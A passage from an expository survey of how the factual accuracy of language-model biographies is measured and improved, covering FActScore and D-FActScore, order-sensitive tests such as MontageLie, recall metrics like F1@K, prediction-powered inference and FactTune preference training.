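| She finished fourth in the slalom | | supports |
| She died in 1990 | | supports |

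Each claim is supported by at least one page, so the FActScore is 8 out of 8, or 100%. D-FActScore treats all eight claims as one group because the text reads as one person's life. The chemist's page supports five of them and the skier's page supports four, so the group is matched to the chemist and the score is 5 out of 8, or 62.5%.

If the model had introduced the skier as a different person and attributed the last three claims to her, there would be two groups, one of five claims and one of three. Every claim would be supported within its group, so D-FActScore would be 100%.

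The two versions make the same eight claims, but only one misleads the reader. A score based only on the list of claims must be the same for both, however accurate the checker is. The truth of a biography therefore depends partly on how its claims are joined, and splitting the text into claims discards that information.

D-FActScore still gives the blended version 62.5%, even though it describes nobody. The metric scores each group of claims against the person who supports the most of them, so a blend of two people scores at least 50% if every claim is true of one or the other. A biography of 20 claims that takes only its date of death from a namesake scores 95%.

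### What the comparison found

Three freelance fact-checkers labelled 300 of the biographies, 100 from each of three models. Two annotators independently labelled a tenth of them. They agreed on how many people a text seemed to describe in 90% to 100% of cases, depending on the model, but on only 74% to 85% of the labels for individual claims. Counting the people was apparently easier than checking the facts.

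The table gives Chiang and Lee's results for these 300 texts, in percentages. The automatic version used GPT-3.5 to extract and group the claims and ChatGPT to check them.

| Model | FActScore, human | D-FActScore, human | FActScore, automatic | D-FActScore, automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3 | 92.1 | 98.7 | 96.3 |
| Llama-13b-chat | 94.8 | 78.4 | 95.3 | 86.4 |
| Tulu-v2-13b-dpo | 91.9 | 83.2 | 95.8 | 88.5 |

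By the human labels, Llama scores 2.9 points higher than Tulu, another open model, on FActScore but 4.8 points lower on D-FActScore. Chiang and Lee attribute this to Llama being good at copying sentences from the passages, while Tulu copied less but was better at distinguishing between people. Llama's texts drew on information about 1.7 people on average but appeared to describe only one. ChatGPT's drew on information about 2.3 people and appeared to describe 2.2.

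The change in ranking is less certain than the gap between the two scores, because automatic scoring of the same texts puts Tulu first on both measures. Automatic scoring also overestimates D-FActScore by 4 to 8 points, so it misses some of the problem it was designed to detect.

Chiang and Lee attribute the gap between the scores to a model's tendency to mix people up. Some of the gap may instead arise because FActScore accepts support from any Wikipedia page, whereas D-FActScore uses only one person's page. The claim about Zamfir Arbore's newspaper work, which his own page doesn't mention, would pass under FActScore and fail under D-FActScore, although nobody has confused him with anyone else.

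Chiang and Lee also scored biographies for all 500 names automatically, adding Llama-70b-chat and Vicuna-7b. Llama-70b-chat had a D-FActScore of 86.4%, barely above the 86.0% of the much smaller Llama-13b-chat, and Vicuna-7b scored 87.7%. The results show that FActScore can be about 16 points too high when a model often blends two people's lives. They don't show how often current models do this when asked for an ordinary biography, because all five models date from 2023 and Chiang and Lee chose the names for their ambiguity.

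### Order and cause

A text can also mislead by the way it joins true claims about the right person. Chiang and Lee give the example of a sentence saying that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are true, but the second doesn't explain the first. Chiang and Lee did not try to measure such errors.

The order of claims can imply a cause even when no word states one. Marie Curie's affair with Langevin came after the death of her husband, Pierre. A biography that left out the dates and mentioned the affair first would suggest that she had been unfaithful to Pierre, even though each claim would pass a separate check.

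Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) built a test of this, MontageLie, in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*. They took 1,303 correct summaries of books and television episodes. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, split each summary into events in chronological order. A program then shuffled the events, and the model wrote a new text by adding them one at a time, with instructions to treat each as happening after the last. In one example, the original order puts Mike's violence before his breakup with Amy and her outing with John. The reordered version puts the outing first, so it seems to have provoked the violence.

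Each summary has four misleading versions, which differ in how many pairs of events are in the wrong order. In the easiest to detect, 80% to 90% of the pairs are reversed, and in the hardest only 5% to 15%. A summary with ten events has 45 pairs, so its hardest version reverses three to six of them. People checked 200 of the misleading versions and found that at least 96% at each level of difficulty changed the story's meaning and at least 98% kept the events themselves intact.

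Zheng and colleagues then measured how well different methods distinguished the correct summaries from the misleading ones. Their measure, AUC-ROC, is the chance that a correct summary scores higher than a misleading one, so guessing gives 50%. FActScore, with GPT-4o mini as the checker, got 50.45%. The best method that checked sentences instead of smaller claims got 56.63%. GPT-4o mini got 64.23% when it compared the whole summary with the whole source.

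Splitting therefore removed nearly all the evidence of reordering, but reading the whole text was not a reliable alternative. GPT-4o mini is a 2024 model, and a stronger judge might do much better. Biographies are probably easier to judge than these stories because they usually give dates.

Zheng and colleagues' own repair, DoveScore, separates claims about events from descriptions that don't depend on time. It checks both against the source and then compares the order of the supported events in the two texts. The formula is

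DoveScore = α × (share of events supported) × (order score) + (1 − α) × (share of descriptions supported),

where α is the proportion of claims that are about events, and the order score is 1 minus the share of event pairs in the wrong order. Suppose a text has six events and four descriptions, all supported, but six of the 15 pairs of events are reversed. The order score is 0.6, so DoveScore is 0.6 × 1 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.76. FActScore would be 100%.

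DoveScore reached 65.25% on MontageLie, about 15 points higher than FActScore but only one point higher than the same model given the whole text. On the hardest versions it scored 57.87%, slightly below the 59.24% of Qwen-3-32b, an open model given the whole text. Adding order back to the claims helped about as much as leaving the text whole, but accuracy was still low.

### Keeping the context with the claim

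Defenders of claim-by-claim checking can reply that the extraction was careless. If the extracted claims include "Amy's outing with John came before Mike's violence", an ordinary checker can reject that one. Developers have already made extraction take more account of context. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) describes two examples. SAFE rewrites vague references after extracting claims, and VeriScore considers neighbouring sentences while extracting them. The extraction in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) also restores missing relations of time, cause and comparison.

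In *Molecular Facts*, Gunjal and Durrett (2024) tested whether rewriting claims helps when several people share a name. In their example, replacing "she" with "Ann Jansson" is not enough, because more than one person has that name, so the claim needs "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer". They compared each of 726 labelled claims from Chiang and Lee's biographies with the pages of everyone who shared the name. They counted a verdict as correct only if it matched the human label and was based on the right person's page.

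The checker's accuracy was 68.7% on the original claims and between 73.4% and 76.2% on claims rewritten by three different methods. On unsupported claims, which matter most for catching biographies that blend different people, accuracy rose from 22.4% to 38.8% with the best method. These percentages imply about 116 unsupported claims, of which the checker caught 26 before rewriting and 45 after, so it still accepted most of them.

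Adding context also conflicts with splitting, a problem *DnDScore* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) describes. Splitting isolates one piece of information and rewriting adds others, so it's no longer clear which part the checker should verify. In Gunjal and Durrett's example, "The album was released in 2018" becomes a claim that the compilation album "Blackpink in Your Area" was released in 2018. If the source confirms the date but doesn't call the album a compilation, a checker may reject a correct date. Gunjal and Durrett estimate that 1.7% to 9.6% of rewritten claims carry such unnecessary detail, depending on the method. *DnDScore* addresses the problem by showing the checker the context alongside the claim.

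In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) measured how much missing context matters by checking each claim twice, once as extracted and once with as much context as possible. For example, John Smith, a podcast guest, might support government regulations on electric vehicles but oppose regulations in other areas. A checker given only "John Smith supports government regulations" could find that opposition and wrongly reject the claim.

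One test used answers from Microsoft Copilot and four extraction methods already designed to preserve context. The verdict differed between the shorter and fuller versions of 11.5% to 13.5% of claims. For another 7% to 10%, both versions passed, but the evidence found for the shorter one did not support the fuller one. That can happen when "Miller has been described as an architect" comes from a sentence about Stephen Miller and immigration policy, and the search finds a John Miller who designs buildings. Some of the changed verdicts may be noise, because each version had its own web search.

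*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) keeps a claim's context in separate labels. "France has a population of 64.5 million" carries one label for the year and another for the exclusion of overseas departments, and the checker can mark one label wrong without rejecting the rest. On 157 ChatGPT biographies from the FActScore study, TriQua's scores differed from the human scores by about 8 points on average, compared with about 9 for VeriScore. But the human scores are also shares of supported claims, so this test can't show whether TriQua would detect a biography that blends different people's lives. In a separate test on short claims with the evidence supplied, Liu and colleagues got the best overall results by checking each claim as a whole.

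Even careful claim extraction may lose what a text implies. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion that guarantees that splitting a claim preserves its truth, and notes that even a split that does so may lose what a reader would infer. No method of splitting can restore context that the writer left out. *Latent Causal Void* (2026) describes news articles that are accurate sentence by sentence but mislead by omission, and looks for the missing facts in other reports from the same time.

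## Measuring what a biography leaves out

Factual precision ignores omissions. Factual recall accounts for them by measuring what fraction of the facts a biography should include appear in it. Counting the claims in a biography gives the denominator of precision, but the denominator of recall is the number of facts the biography should include, which neither the biography nor the prompt specifies.

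Suppose a physics teacher lists ten facts that a biography of Marie Curie should include, and a social historian lists a different ten. The laboratory biography given earlier might contain eight of the teacher's facts and two of the historian's, while the life biography might contain two of the teacher's and eight of the historian's. Each biography would then have 80% recall against one list and 20% against the other, although neither list is wrong.

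Some researchers have tried to get around this by listing facts for each person and treating the list as the reference answer. Others skip the list and choose a number of supported claims that counts as enough.

### A fixed list of facts

In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) extracted facts about 524 well-known computer scientists from Wikipedia, then asked ChatGPT for a bullet-point biography of each person's contributions and achievements. They also asked ChatGPT whether the biography was consistent with each fact, with "yes", "no" and "uncertain" as the possible answers. The score is the share of "yes" among the "yes" and "no" answers.

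In multiagent debate, several copies of a model answer separately, read each other's answers and revise their own. In a test of this technique, a single copy scored 66.0%, a copy that criticised its own draft scored 68.3%, and debating copies scored 73.8%.

A fixed list makes this test easy to run and gives every method the same standard. Because the comparison starts from the list rather than the biography, it could also reveal omissions. But Du and colleagues ignored "uncertain" verdicts, and that is the natural verdict when a biography doesn't mention a fact. Suppose a list has ten facts, and a biography agrees with six, contradicts three and leaves one out. It scores 6 out of 9, or 67%. If the model deletes the three errors without replacing them, the score rises to 100%, while recall stays at 60%. A biography that mentioned only one of the ten facts, correctly, would also score 100%.

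Du and colleagues observed that the debating copies tended to disagree about facts they were unsure of and to leave them out. Removing errors is an improvement, but the score can't show how much of the gain came from correcting them and how much from saying less. The question is also ambiguous about omissions. A biography that never mentions a prize is strictly consistent with the person having won it, so ChatGPT might sometimes have answered "yes" when a fact was missing.

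The list also restricts the task. The prompt asks only about a person's work as a computer scientist, and the expected content is whatever Du and colleagues took from Wikipedia. They acknowledge that their method would miss any errors a biography contains on matters outside the list.

Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Integrative Decoding*, used 250 of these computer scientists and narrowed the prompt further, to a list of five major achievements or contributions. They also reversed the comparison by having GPT-4 judge each statement in the answer, using the facts from Wikipedia and the model's own knowledge of the person. They reported the share of statements that were correct and the average number of correct statements, because a model sometimes listed fewer than five.

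With a limit of five statements, no model can gain by writing more, and an answer is less likely to go beyond what the reference covers. The share of correct statements can rise without their number rising, so it helps to report both. Self-reflection, for example, gives a model several of its own answers and asks it to write a new one from the facts in them. With Google's Gemma 2, this method raised the share of correct statements from 37.2% to 38.9%, but the number stayed at 1.80 per person. The model had apparently listed slightly fewer wrong statements. Cheng and colleagues' method, integrative decoding, also starts from several answers, but chooses each word of the new answer by combining predictions based on each of them. It raised the share to 52.4% and the number to 2.52.

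Even so, there's no single correct set of five achievements. Integrative decoding produced five statements about the software engineer David Parnas, and all of them counted as correct. One credited him with "information hiding", another with the separation of concerns and a third with modular programming. These are closely related ideas about dividing software into parts, and a reader might have preferred one statement about them and two about something else, but the score would be the same.

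### Estimating the score from a few good labels

Checking biographies against a list of facts also takes many judgments. With 20 facts for each of 524 people, an evaluator would have to judge more than 10,000 pairs of a biography and a fact. Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method for combining a few careful but expensive judgments with many cheap ones that are often wrong.

Let each judgment be 1 if the biography is consistent with the fact and 0 if it isn't. A cheap judge gives verdicts c on a large set of N pairs. On a small set of n pairs, the evaluator has both the cheap verdict c and a trusted verdict t. The estimate is

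estimate = (average of c over the N pairs) + (average of t − c over the n pairs).

The second term measures the cheap judge's average error, and adding it to the first term corrects the estimate. Suppose the cheap judge labels 84% of 10,000 pairs consistent. It labels 86% of another 250 pairs consistent, but only 80% of those are consistent according to the trusted verdicts. The cheap judge therefore overestimates consistency by about 6 points, and the corrected estimate is 78%.

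With only the 250 trusted verdicts, the evaluator would have reported 80%, with a 95% margin of error of about 5.0 points. If the cheap judge is wrong on 10% of pairs, the combined estimate has a margin of about 3.9 points, which would otherwise take about 400 trusted verdicts. The margin shrinks because t − c is zero for most pairs and so varies less than t. If the cheap judge were little better than a coin toss, t − c would vary more than t and the method would widen the margin. A later version, PPI++, therefore multiplies the cheap verdicts by a weight, which the evaluator can lower towards zero when those verdicts aren't informative.

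*Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) extended this to several cheap judges with different prices. Its estimator, MultiPPI, uses the pairs with trusted verdicts to measure how closely the judges' verdicts vary with the trusted ones and with each other. It then sets how often to use each combination of judges and how much weight to give each verdict, to minimize the estimate's variance within a fixed budget.

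Cowen-Breen and colleagues ran one test on biographies of Du and colleagues' 524 computer scientists, written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. They estimated how often a biography was consistent with the fact paired with it. The cheap judges were one, two or three copies of a smaller model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, which debated each pair for one or two rounds. Across 500,000 simulated trials with 250 trusted verdicts, MultiPPI had a smaller average squared error at every budget than the trusted verdicts alone or the earlier versions of the method. Its 95% confidence intervals were slightly too narrow at large budgets, where they contained the correct value about 94% of the time. This problem went away when the number of trusted verdicts grew along with the budget.

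The method estimates the result that the trusted judge would have given on all the pairs. In this experiment, the trusted verdict was a majority vote of five judgments by Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model that had written the biographies. Cowen-Breen and colleagues cite Du and colleagues as reporting over 95% agreement between this kind of vote and human annotators. However, if Gemini 2.5 Pro tends to overlook its own mistakes, the estimate will include that bias, and its small margin of error will not account for it.

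With good labels, the method could fix the problem described earlier for FActScore, that a checker's average error depends on which model wrote the biographies. An evaluator comparing a model before and after training would need some trusted verdicts on both sets of biographies, because a correction measured on one set may be wrong for the other. However, a more precise score doesn't make the list of facts more complete.

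### A list that grows

Complete lists take a lot of work to compile. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Framework for Political Biography Extraction*, describe a political science dataset on cabinet ministers in 141 countries that took more than 30 research assistants several years. Even though the researchers had decided in advance which details to record, agreement between coders was only about 0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and below 0.70 for some details.

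*PolitNuggets* (Zhu, 2026) instead built reference biographies from the findings of the AI systems under test. The test covers 400 politicians, half American legislators and half cabinet members from other countries. Each system searches the web and lists events, such as a post held at an organisation between certain years. A first batch of runs supplied an initial reference for each person. When a later run found a new event, a judge model, GPT-5 mini, checked it against the web passages the system had saved, and Zhu added the event to the reference if the passages supported it.

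He then compared the lists in both directions. If P is the set of events a system reports and G is the reference,

precision = |P ∩ G| / |P|, and recall = |P ∩ G| / |G|,

where P ∩ G is the set of events in both. Suppose the reference has ten events and a system reports eight, six of which match. Against a fixed list, its precision is 6 out of 8 and its recall is 6 out of 10. If the judge finds that the other two events are supported, they join the reference. Precision becomes 8 out of 8 and recall becomes 8 out of 12, or 67%. A system therefore loses nothing by finding something that the list's author didn't know, as it would with a fixed list.

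For the American politicians, Grok 4 Fast had a precision of 89.0% and a recall of 70.3%, while Google's Gemini Deep Research had 91.2% and 67.8%. For the foreign politicians, recall fell to 62.0% and 57.7%, but precision fell by only about 2 points. Both systems therefore missed more of the foreign politicians' careers, which precision alone would not have shown. Zhu chose mostly cheaper models and ran the tests in late 2025, so newer systems may well miss less.

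The reference seems fairly accurate. Zhu checked 2,243 of its events with a separate search service and found 82 errors, or about 3.7%. For 40 politicians, scores based on human judgments correlated at 0.87 with the judge model's scores. The reference's completeness is harder to establish, because it contains only events that at least one system found. Suppose a politician's career has 20 events, the systems together find 12, and one of them finds 9. That system's recall is 75% by the pooled reference, but its true recall is 45%. If every system misses a minister's early career because the records exist only on paper, the omission doesn't lower any system's measured recall.

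Zhu also made the task much narrower than "tell me a bio". The reference is mainly a list of posts, degrees and relatives. A year as a junior minister counts as much as a term as prime minister, and the list doesn't show how one event led to another. The main scores leave out everything already on the person's Wikipedia page, because Zhu wanted to test whether systems could find obscure facts. A reader who asks for a biography would usually want the well-known facts first.

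### A target number of claims

Making a list for every person or topic is impractical when prompts are varied. Jerry Wei, Yang and colleagues (2024), a different group from SimpleQA's, proposed a substitute in *Long-form factuality in large language models*. They created LongFact, a set of prompts asking for long answers on 38 topics, and SAFE, a four-step automatic checker.

1. A language model splits the answer into claims.
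2. It rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone, for example by replacing a pronoun with a name.
3. It discards claims that aren't relevant to the prompt.
4. For each remaining claim, it writes Google searches, reads the results and decides whether they support the claim.

To test SAFE, Jerry Wei and colleagues used about 16,000 claims that Min and colleagues' annotators had labelled for FActScore. SAFE agreed with the annotators on 72% of them. When the researchers examined 100 of the disagreements, they sided with SAFE in 76. The annotators could use only Wikipedia, while SAFE could search the web, so some disagreements probably reflect different evidence rather than carelessness. The evidence source may matter less to a model's total than to judgments of individual claims. *FactAlign* (2024) describes a version of SAFE that uses Wikipedia instead of Google. Its counts of supported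 claims correlated with SAFE's at 0.93, and its counts of unsupported claims at 0.82.

SAFE supplies the number of supported claims, S, and the number of relevant claims checked, N. Precision is S / N. For recall, the evaluator picks a number K and treats an answer as complete once it has K supported claims:

R_K = min(1, S / K).

F1@K is the harmonic mean of the two,

F1@K = 2 × precision × R_K / (precision + R_K),

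or zero if no claim is supported. A harmonic mean is closer to the lower of two numbers than an ordinary average is, so an answer needs both to score well.

Suppose answer A has 12 supported claims and 3 unsupported ones, and answer B has 30 supported and 10 unsupported. A's precision is 0.80 and B's is 0.75. The table shows the effect of changing K.

| K | Recall of A | Recall of B | F1@K of A | F1@K of B | Better answer |
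|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.889 | 0.857 | A |
| 13 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.857 | 0.857 | Tie |
| 20 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.686 | 0.857 | B |
| 40 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.436 | 0.750 | B |

At K = 10 both answers count as complete, so the more precise one wins. At K = 20, A has only 60% of the required claims, so B wins easily. The answers and the verdicts on their claims are the same in every row, and only K, the number of claims the evaluator thinks a good answer should contain, changes.

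K also determines when guessing raises the expected score. When S is less than K, F1@K simplifies to 2S / (N + K), so adding a claim raises the expected score if the claim's chance of being supported is greater than half the current F1@K. At K = 20, answer A scores 0.686, so adding a claim with a 35% chance of being supported would raise its expected score. Once an answer has K supported claims, recall can't rise, and another claim helps only if its chance of being supported is greater than the share of the answer's existing claims that are supported. At K = 10, a claim added to A would need a chance above 80%.

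A high K is easier to defend on LongFact than for a biography prompt. *FactAlign* follows SAFE in adding a request for as many details and examples as possible to each prompt, so the user has asked for a long answer. "Tell me a bio of Marie Curie" contains no such request, so any K is the evaluator's choice.

*HalluLens* (2025) describes the target K as based on the length that people prefer, but its summary of the LongFact results uses two targets, and GPT-4 Turbo scores 95.0 at 64 and 66.4 at 178. *FactAlign* uses 100, and Cheng and colleagues use 128. In *FACTCORRECTOR*, Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues (2026) set K to the median number of claims. This avoids an arbitrary round number but makes K depend on how much the models write. If they all made twice as many claims, an unchanged biography that had met the target could fall short of it.

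Still, F1@K detects a kind of failure that precision misses. Cheng and colleagues also tried self-reflection on LongFact prompts with GLM-4, an open model. Precision rose slightly, from 87.2% to 88.7%, but recall at K = 128 fell from 62.7% to 36.8%, or from roughly 80 supported claims per answer to 47. F1@128 fell from 72.5% to 49.9%. Whatever the right length is, anyone choosing between the two versions would want to know that one gives much less information.

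Unlike ordinary recall, R_K measures only the number of supported claims, so any K of them earn full marks. Twenty claims about Marie Curie's schooling count as much as twenty spread across her life and work. The earlier 12-claim biography of Mary I would have a perfect score at K = 12 even though it omits how she came to the throne. A list of facts could have included this, but someone would first have had to decide that it belonged there.

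## Preference pairs made from fact checks: FactTune

People can tell which of two biographies contains fewer errors, but checking them is slow. Professional fact-checkers needed about nine minutes per biography in the FActScore study. At that rate, checking the 2,960 biographies that Tian and colleagues wanted to train on would have taken about 440 hours. They had an automatic checker label the preference pairs instead and called the method FactTune.

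"Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality" argues that models need training on these preference pairs because ordinary pretraining does little to favor true statements. For example, if asked where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born, a model that nearly always answers "idk, probably Paris?" is right, but pretraining penalizes it heavily whenever the training text phrases the answer differently. A model that spreads its guesses over many phrasings and many cities, including wrong ones, gets a smaller penalty. Training on preference pairs can penalize the wrong cities directly.

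### From ten biographies to 45 pairs

The preprint of 2023 describes these steps.

1. Tian and colleagues chose 355 well-known people with Wikipedia pages, 296 for training and 59 for testing.
2. Llama-1, an open model from Meta with seven billion parameters, wrote ten short biographies of each person. Random sampling made the ten differ.
3. The checker gave each biography a truthfulness score.
4. Tian and colleagues paired each biography with every other biography of the same person and labelled the higher-scoring one as preferred. They dropped ties.
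5. The model in training first learned to imitate all the biographies through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). It then learned from the pairs through DPO.

Ten biographies per person make 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs, so 296 people give at most 13,320 pairs, because ties are dropped. These pairs contain less information than their number suggests, because they all come from 2,960 scores. The label also doesn't record the size of the difference. A biography with 90% of its claims supported is labeled as preferred whether the other has 89% or 40%. If a biography has 25 claims, one wrong verdict changes its score by four percentage points, which is enough to reverse a close pair.

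### The DPO objective

DPO adjusts the model to make this quantity as small as possible:

L = −E[ log sigmoid( β log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)) ) ]

Here x is the prompt, y_w is the preferred biography and y_l is the rejected one. π(y | x) is the probability that the model being trained assigns to a biography y, and π_ref(y | x) is the probability that a frozen copy of the model, saved before DPO began, assigns to it. Each ratio measures how much more or less probable a biography has become during training. E is the average over all pairs, and β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the frozen copy.

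When training starts, the two models are identical, so both ratios are 1 and the penalty for each pair is −log 0.5, or 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1 and training makes the preferred biography 20 times as probable as before and the rejected one half as probable. The logarithms of the two ratios are 3.00 and −0.69. Their difference times β is 0.37, sigmoid(0.37) is 0.59, and the penalty falls to −log 0.59, or 0.53.

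The formula comes from the Bradley-Terry model. Rafailov and colleagues, who introduced DPO in 2023, started from a common training aim, which is to earn a high average reward without moving far from the frozen copy. For the model that meets this aim best, the reward of an answer satisfies

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x),

where Z(x) depends only on the prompt. Both biographies answer the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels in the difference between their rewards. Putting that difference into the Bradley-Terry penalty gives the DPO objective.

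The model learns whatever distinguishes the higher-scoring biographies, which may include their length, tone or choice of topics as well as their accuracy, because nothing in the objective refers to truth. For example, *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) describes how DPO on fact-checked pairs can teach a model to write much shorter answers, since answers with fewer false statements tend to be shorter.

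### Confidence as a substitute for evidence

Tian and colleagues scored the biographies in two ways. One was FActScore, in which GPT-3.5 extracts the claims and a small Llama model checks them. This works only for subjects with a good Wikipedia article.

The other score needs no evidence source. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, so that "Yo-Yo Ma plays the cello" becomes "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?" The question must be specific, because "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?" could also get the answer "basketball". Llama-1 then answers the question 20 times. A program groups matching answers, and the claim's score is the share of answers in the largest group. The biography's score is the average over its claims.

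Suppose a biography says Ma was born in 1951. When asked for the year, Llama-1 answers "1955" 14 times and "1953" six times, so the claim scores 0.7. A biography with the correct year, 1955, would also score 0.7 on that claim, because the score doesn't depend on which year the biography gave. In the peer-reviewed 2024 version, Tian and colleagues explain that they see a biography as a series of questions the model has chosen to answer. The score is meant to steer the model towards questions it can probably answer correctly.

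This relies on the model being well calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the claims to which it gives 70% confidence are correct. A model can be well calibrated on average but poorly calibrated for particular kinds of claim. If its training data often states that Albert Einstein failed mathematics at school, the model may repeat this in all 20 answers. The claim would then score 1.0, although Einstein was good at mathematics.

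*SAC3* (2023) warned that models can consistently give the same wrong answer. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens on trivia and science questions. They called a wrong answer self-consistent if the model repeated it, in the same or equivalent words, in all 15 further samples. Compared with smaller models, larger models made about as many self-consistent errors but far fewer errors of other kinds.

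Tan and colleagues also tested semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers vary and is closely related to FactTune's confidence score. When wrong answers varied between samples, entropy was higher for a wrong answer than for a correct one 82% to 92% of the time, depending on the model and the questions. For self-consistent errors, the figure was 36% to 54%, where guessing would give 50%. This is partly by definition, since they selected these errors for being consistent, but it means a confidence label has almost no chance of detecting them.

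They suggest that common misconceptions in the training data may be one cause, though they didn't test this. These misconceptions probably explain only some of the errors. When one Qwen model repeated a wrong answer to a question, a larger Llama model repeated the same answer on only 9.6% of those questions. A second model could therefore catch many of the errors that checking a model's own confidence would miss.

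The confidence score can also be too low for true claims. "She starred in *Frances Ha*" might become the question "Which film did she star in?", and correct answers could name any of her films. The label therefore favours facts with one short answer, such as a year of birth, though it can still be useful on average. In *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering*, Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues (2025) built pairs based on how well individual facts agreed across several answers. Their method beat one that used outside supervision by an average of 1.95 points on LongFact and a set of biographies.

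### What the training changed

The table shows the biography results for Llama-2, Meta's next open model, in both versions of the paper. The counts are averages per biography. The 2024 version had 125 people in its test set, up from 59 in the earlier version.

| Model | Correct claims (2023) | Incorrect claims (2023) | Share correct (2023) | Correct claims (2024) | Incorrect claims (2024) | Share correct (2024) |
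|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 12.19 | 5.19 | 0.701 | 13.47 | 6.49 | 0.687 |
| Meta's chat model | 19.03 | 6.41 | 0.748 | 21.41 | 6.30 | 0.774 |
| SFT, then FactTune with FActScore | 17.06 | 2.00 | 0.895 | 19.32 | 2.76 | 0.880 |
| SFT, then FactTune with confidence | 11.31 | 2.06 | 0.846 | 11.74 | 3.51 | 0.783 |
| Chat model, then FactTune with FActScore | 19.94 | 4.06 | 0.831 | 20.02 | 4.38 | 0.821 |

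The preprint's headline result is that FactTune's error rate was 58% lower than the chat model's, at 0.105 (1 − 0.895) compared with 0.252 (1 − 0.748). The two models were trained differently, since Meta had made the chat model from Llama-2 using human preferences. When Tian and colleagues applied FactTune to the chat model itself, its error rate fell by a third, from 0.252 to 0.169. In the 2024 version, it fell by only about a fifth. The 2024 abstract gives the headline figure as 53%, but the error rates in the paper's table, 0.226 and 0.120, imply 47%.

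FactTune with FActScore labels made more correct claims and fewer incorrect ones than the SFT model it started from, so its higher score did not come from saying less. With confidence labels, the number of correct claims fell slightly, and the score improved because the model made fewer incorrect claims. In the 2024 version, the model trained with confidence labels scored less than a point above the chat model.

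In the preprint, the chat model still made more correct claims per biography than FactTune (19.03 against 17.06), but it also made over four more errors. If F1@K is applied to these averages, the chat model scores higher only when K is above about 36. A reader who wants a short, reliable biography would probably choose FactTune.

None of the 59 test people were in the training set, so the model can't have learned facts about them from the pairs. It must have become better at selecting which claims to include or at using information it had already learned.

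### One checker for training and testing

Tian and colleagues used FActScore both to label the training pairs and to measure the result. This is risky because FActScore marks some false claims as true. It will sometimes score one biography above another because it missed more of the first one's errors. Training on such pairs could teach the model to make the kinds of false claim that FActScore misses, and a test with FActScore would count those claims as correct.

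Tian and colleagues hired people to count the facts and errors in biographies by the two Llama-1 models, before and after FactTune. The check covered 25 texts per model, according to the 2024 version of the paper. The share of correct facts rose from 0.582 to 0.846 by the human counts and from 0.669 to 0.921 by FActScore.

The gains are almost equal, at 26 and 25 points, which is good evidence that the improvement wasn't just an artifact of the checker. However, the checker underestimated the error rates. It put FactTune's remaining error rate at 7.9%, about half the 15.4% that people found. This made the cut in the error rate look larger, at 76% instead of 63%. Percentage cuts, such as the headline 58%, are especially sensitive to such underestimates because they are calculated by dividing by the original error rate.

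GPT-4 also counted the errors in the texts. Its averages rose and fell with FActScore's across three models and two tasks, biographies and medical questions. The comparison rests on only six averages, but it gives the FActScore results some support because GPT-4 is a different judge from the one used in training.

The human raters used the same Wikipedia article as the checker, so their counts can't show whether training discouraged true claims that Wikipedia lacks. The raters also counted only the facts each biography stated, so they didn't penalize omissions or poor ordering.

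Both seem to have suffered. In the preprint, Tian and colleagues report that the tuned models wrote simpler, less conversational sentences, and that some biographies gave accurate facts out of chronological order. GPT-4 judged FactTune's text less conversational than the SFT model's in 77.5% of 40 Llama-1 samples. This alone needn't be a loss, since a plain style suits an encyclopedia. But in the 2024 version, GPT-4 judged the model trained on FActScore labels more fluent than the SFT model in only 33% of 100 samples, compared with 75% for the model trained on confidence labels.

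The human check would not have penalized omissions or repetition, and FactTune's sample biography of Greta Gerwig has both. The SFT version contains several errors but correctly says that she directed *Lady Bird*. The FactTune version leaves out that she directed it and falsely says that she was nominated for a best actress Oscar for the film, in which she didn't act. It also names *Frances Ha* and *Mistress America* twice each. One sample can't show how common such omissions and repetition are.

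### Training on biographies, testing elsewhere

FactTune's main tests used the same kind of prompt as its training. The 2024 version also trained the chat model on medical questions and tested it on biographies. The share of correct claims rose from 0.774 to 0.796, less than half the gain from training on biographies.

In *Beyond Under-Alignment*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested transfer more widely. They made 2,777 preference pairs from biographies by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, labelled them with FActScore and trained the model with five preference-learning methods, including DPO. They then tested it on biographies and three other tasks. One of these used questions with a false premise, such as why Einstein was awarded the 1922 Nobel Prize in Physics. A good answer points out that he won the 1921 prize. The table gives the DPO results in percentages.

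| Test | Before tuning | DPO on biography pairs | DPO with claim pairs added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 86.37 | 91.94 | 90.69 |
| Open-ended questions | 69.14 | 72.32 | 69.49 |
| False-premise questions | 82.91 | 56.01 | 67.30 |
| Short factual questions | 74.29 | 70.21 | 77.27 |
| Average | 78.18 | 72.62 | 76.19 |

Biography scores improved by more than five points, while accuracy on false-premise questions fell by 27 points. Someone who tested only biographies would have concluded that the model had become more truthful. The effect depends on the model, though, since the same training raised Llama-2's accuracy on false-premise questions from 22.99% to 36.18%.

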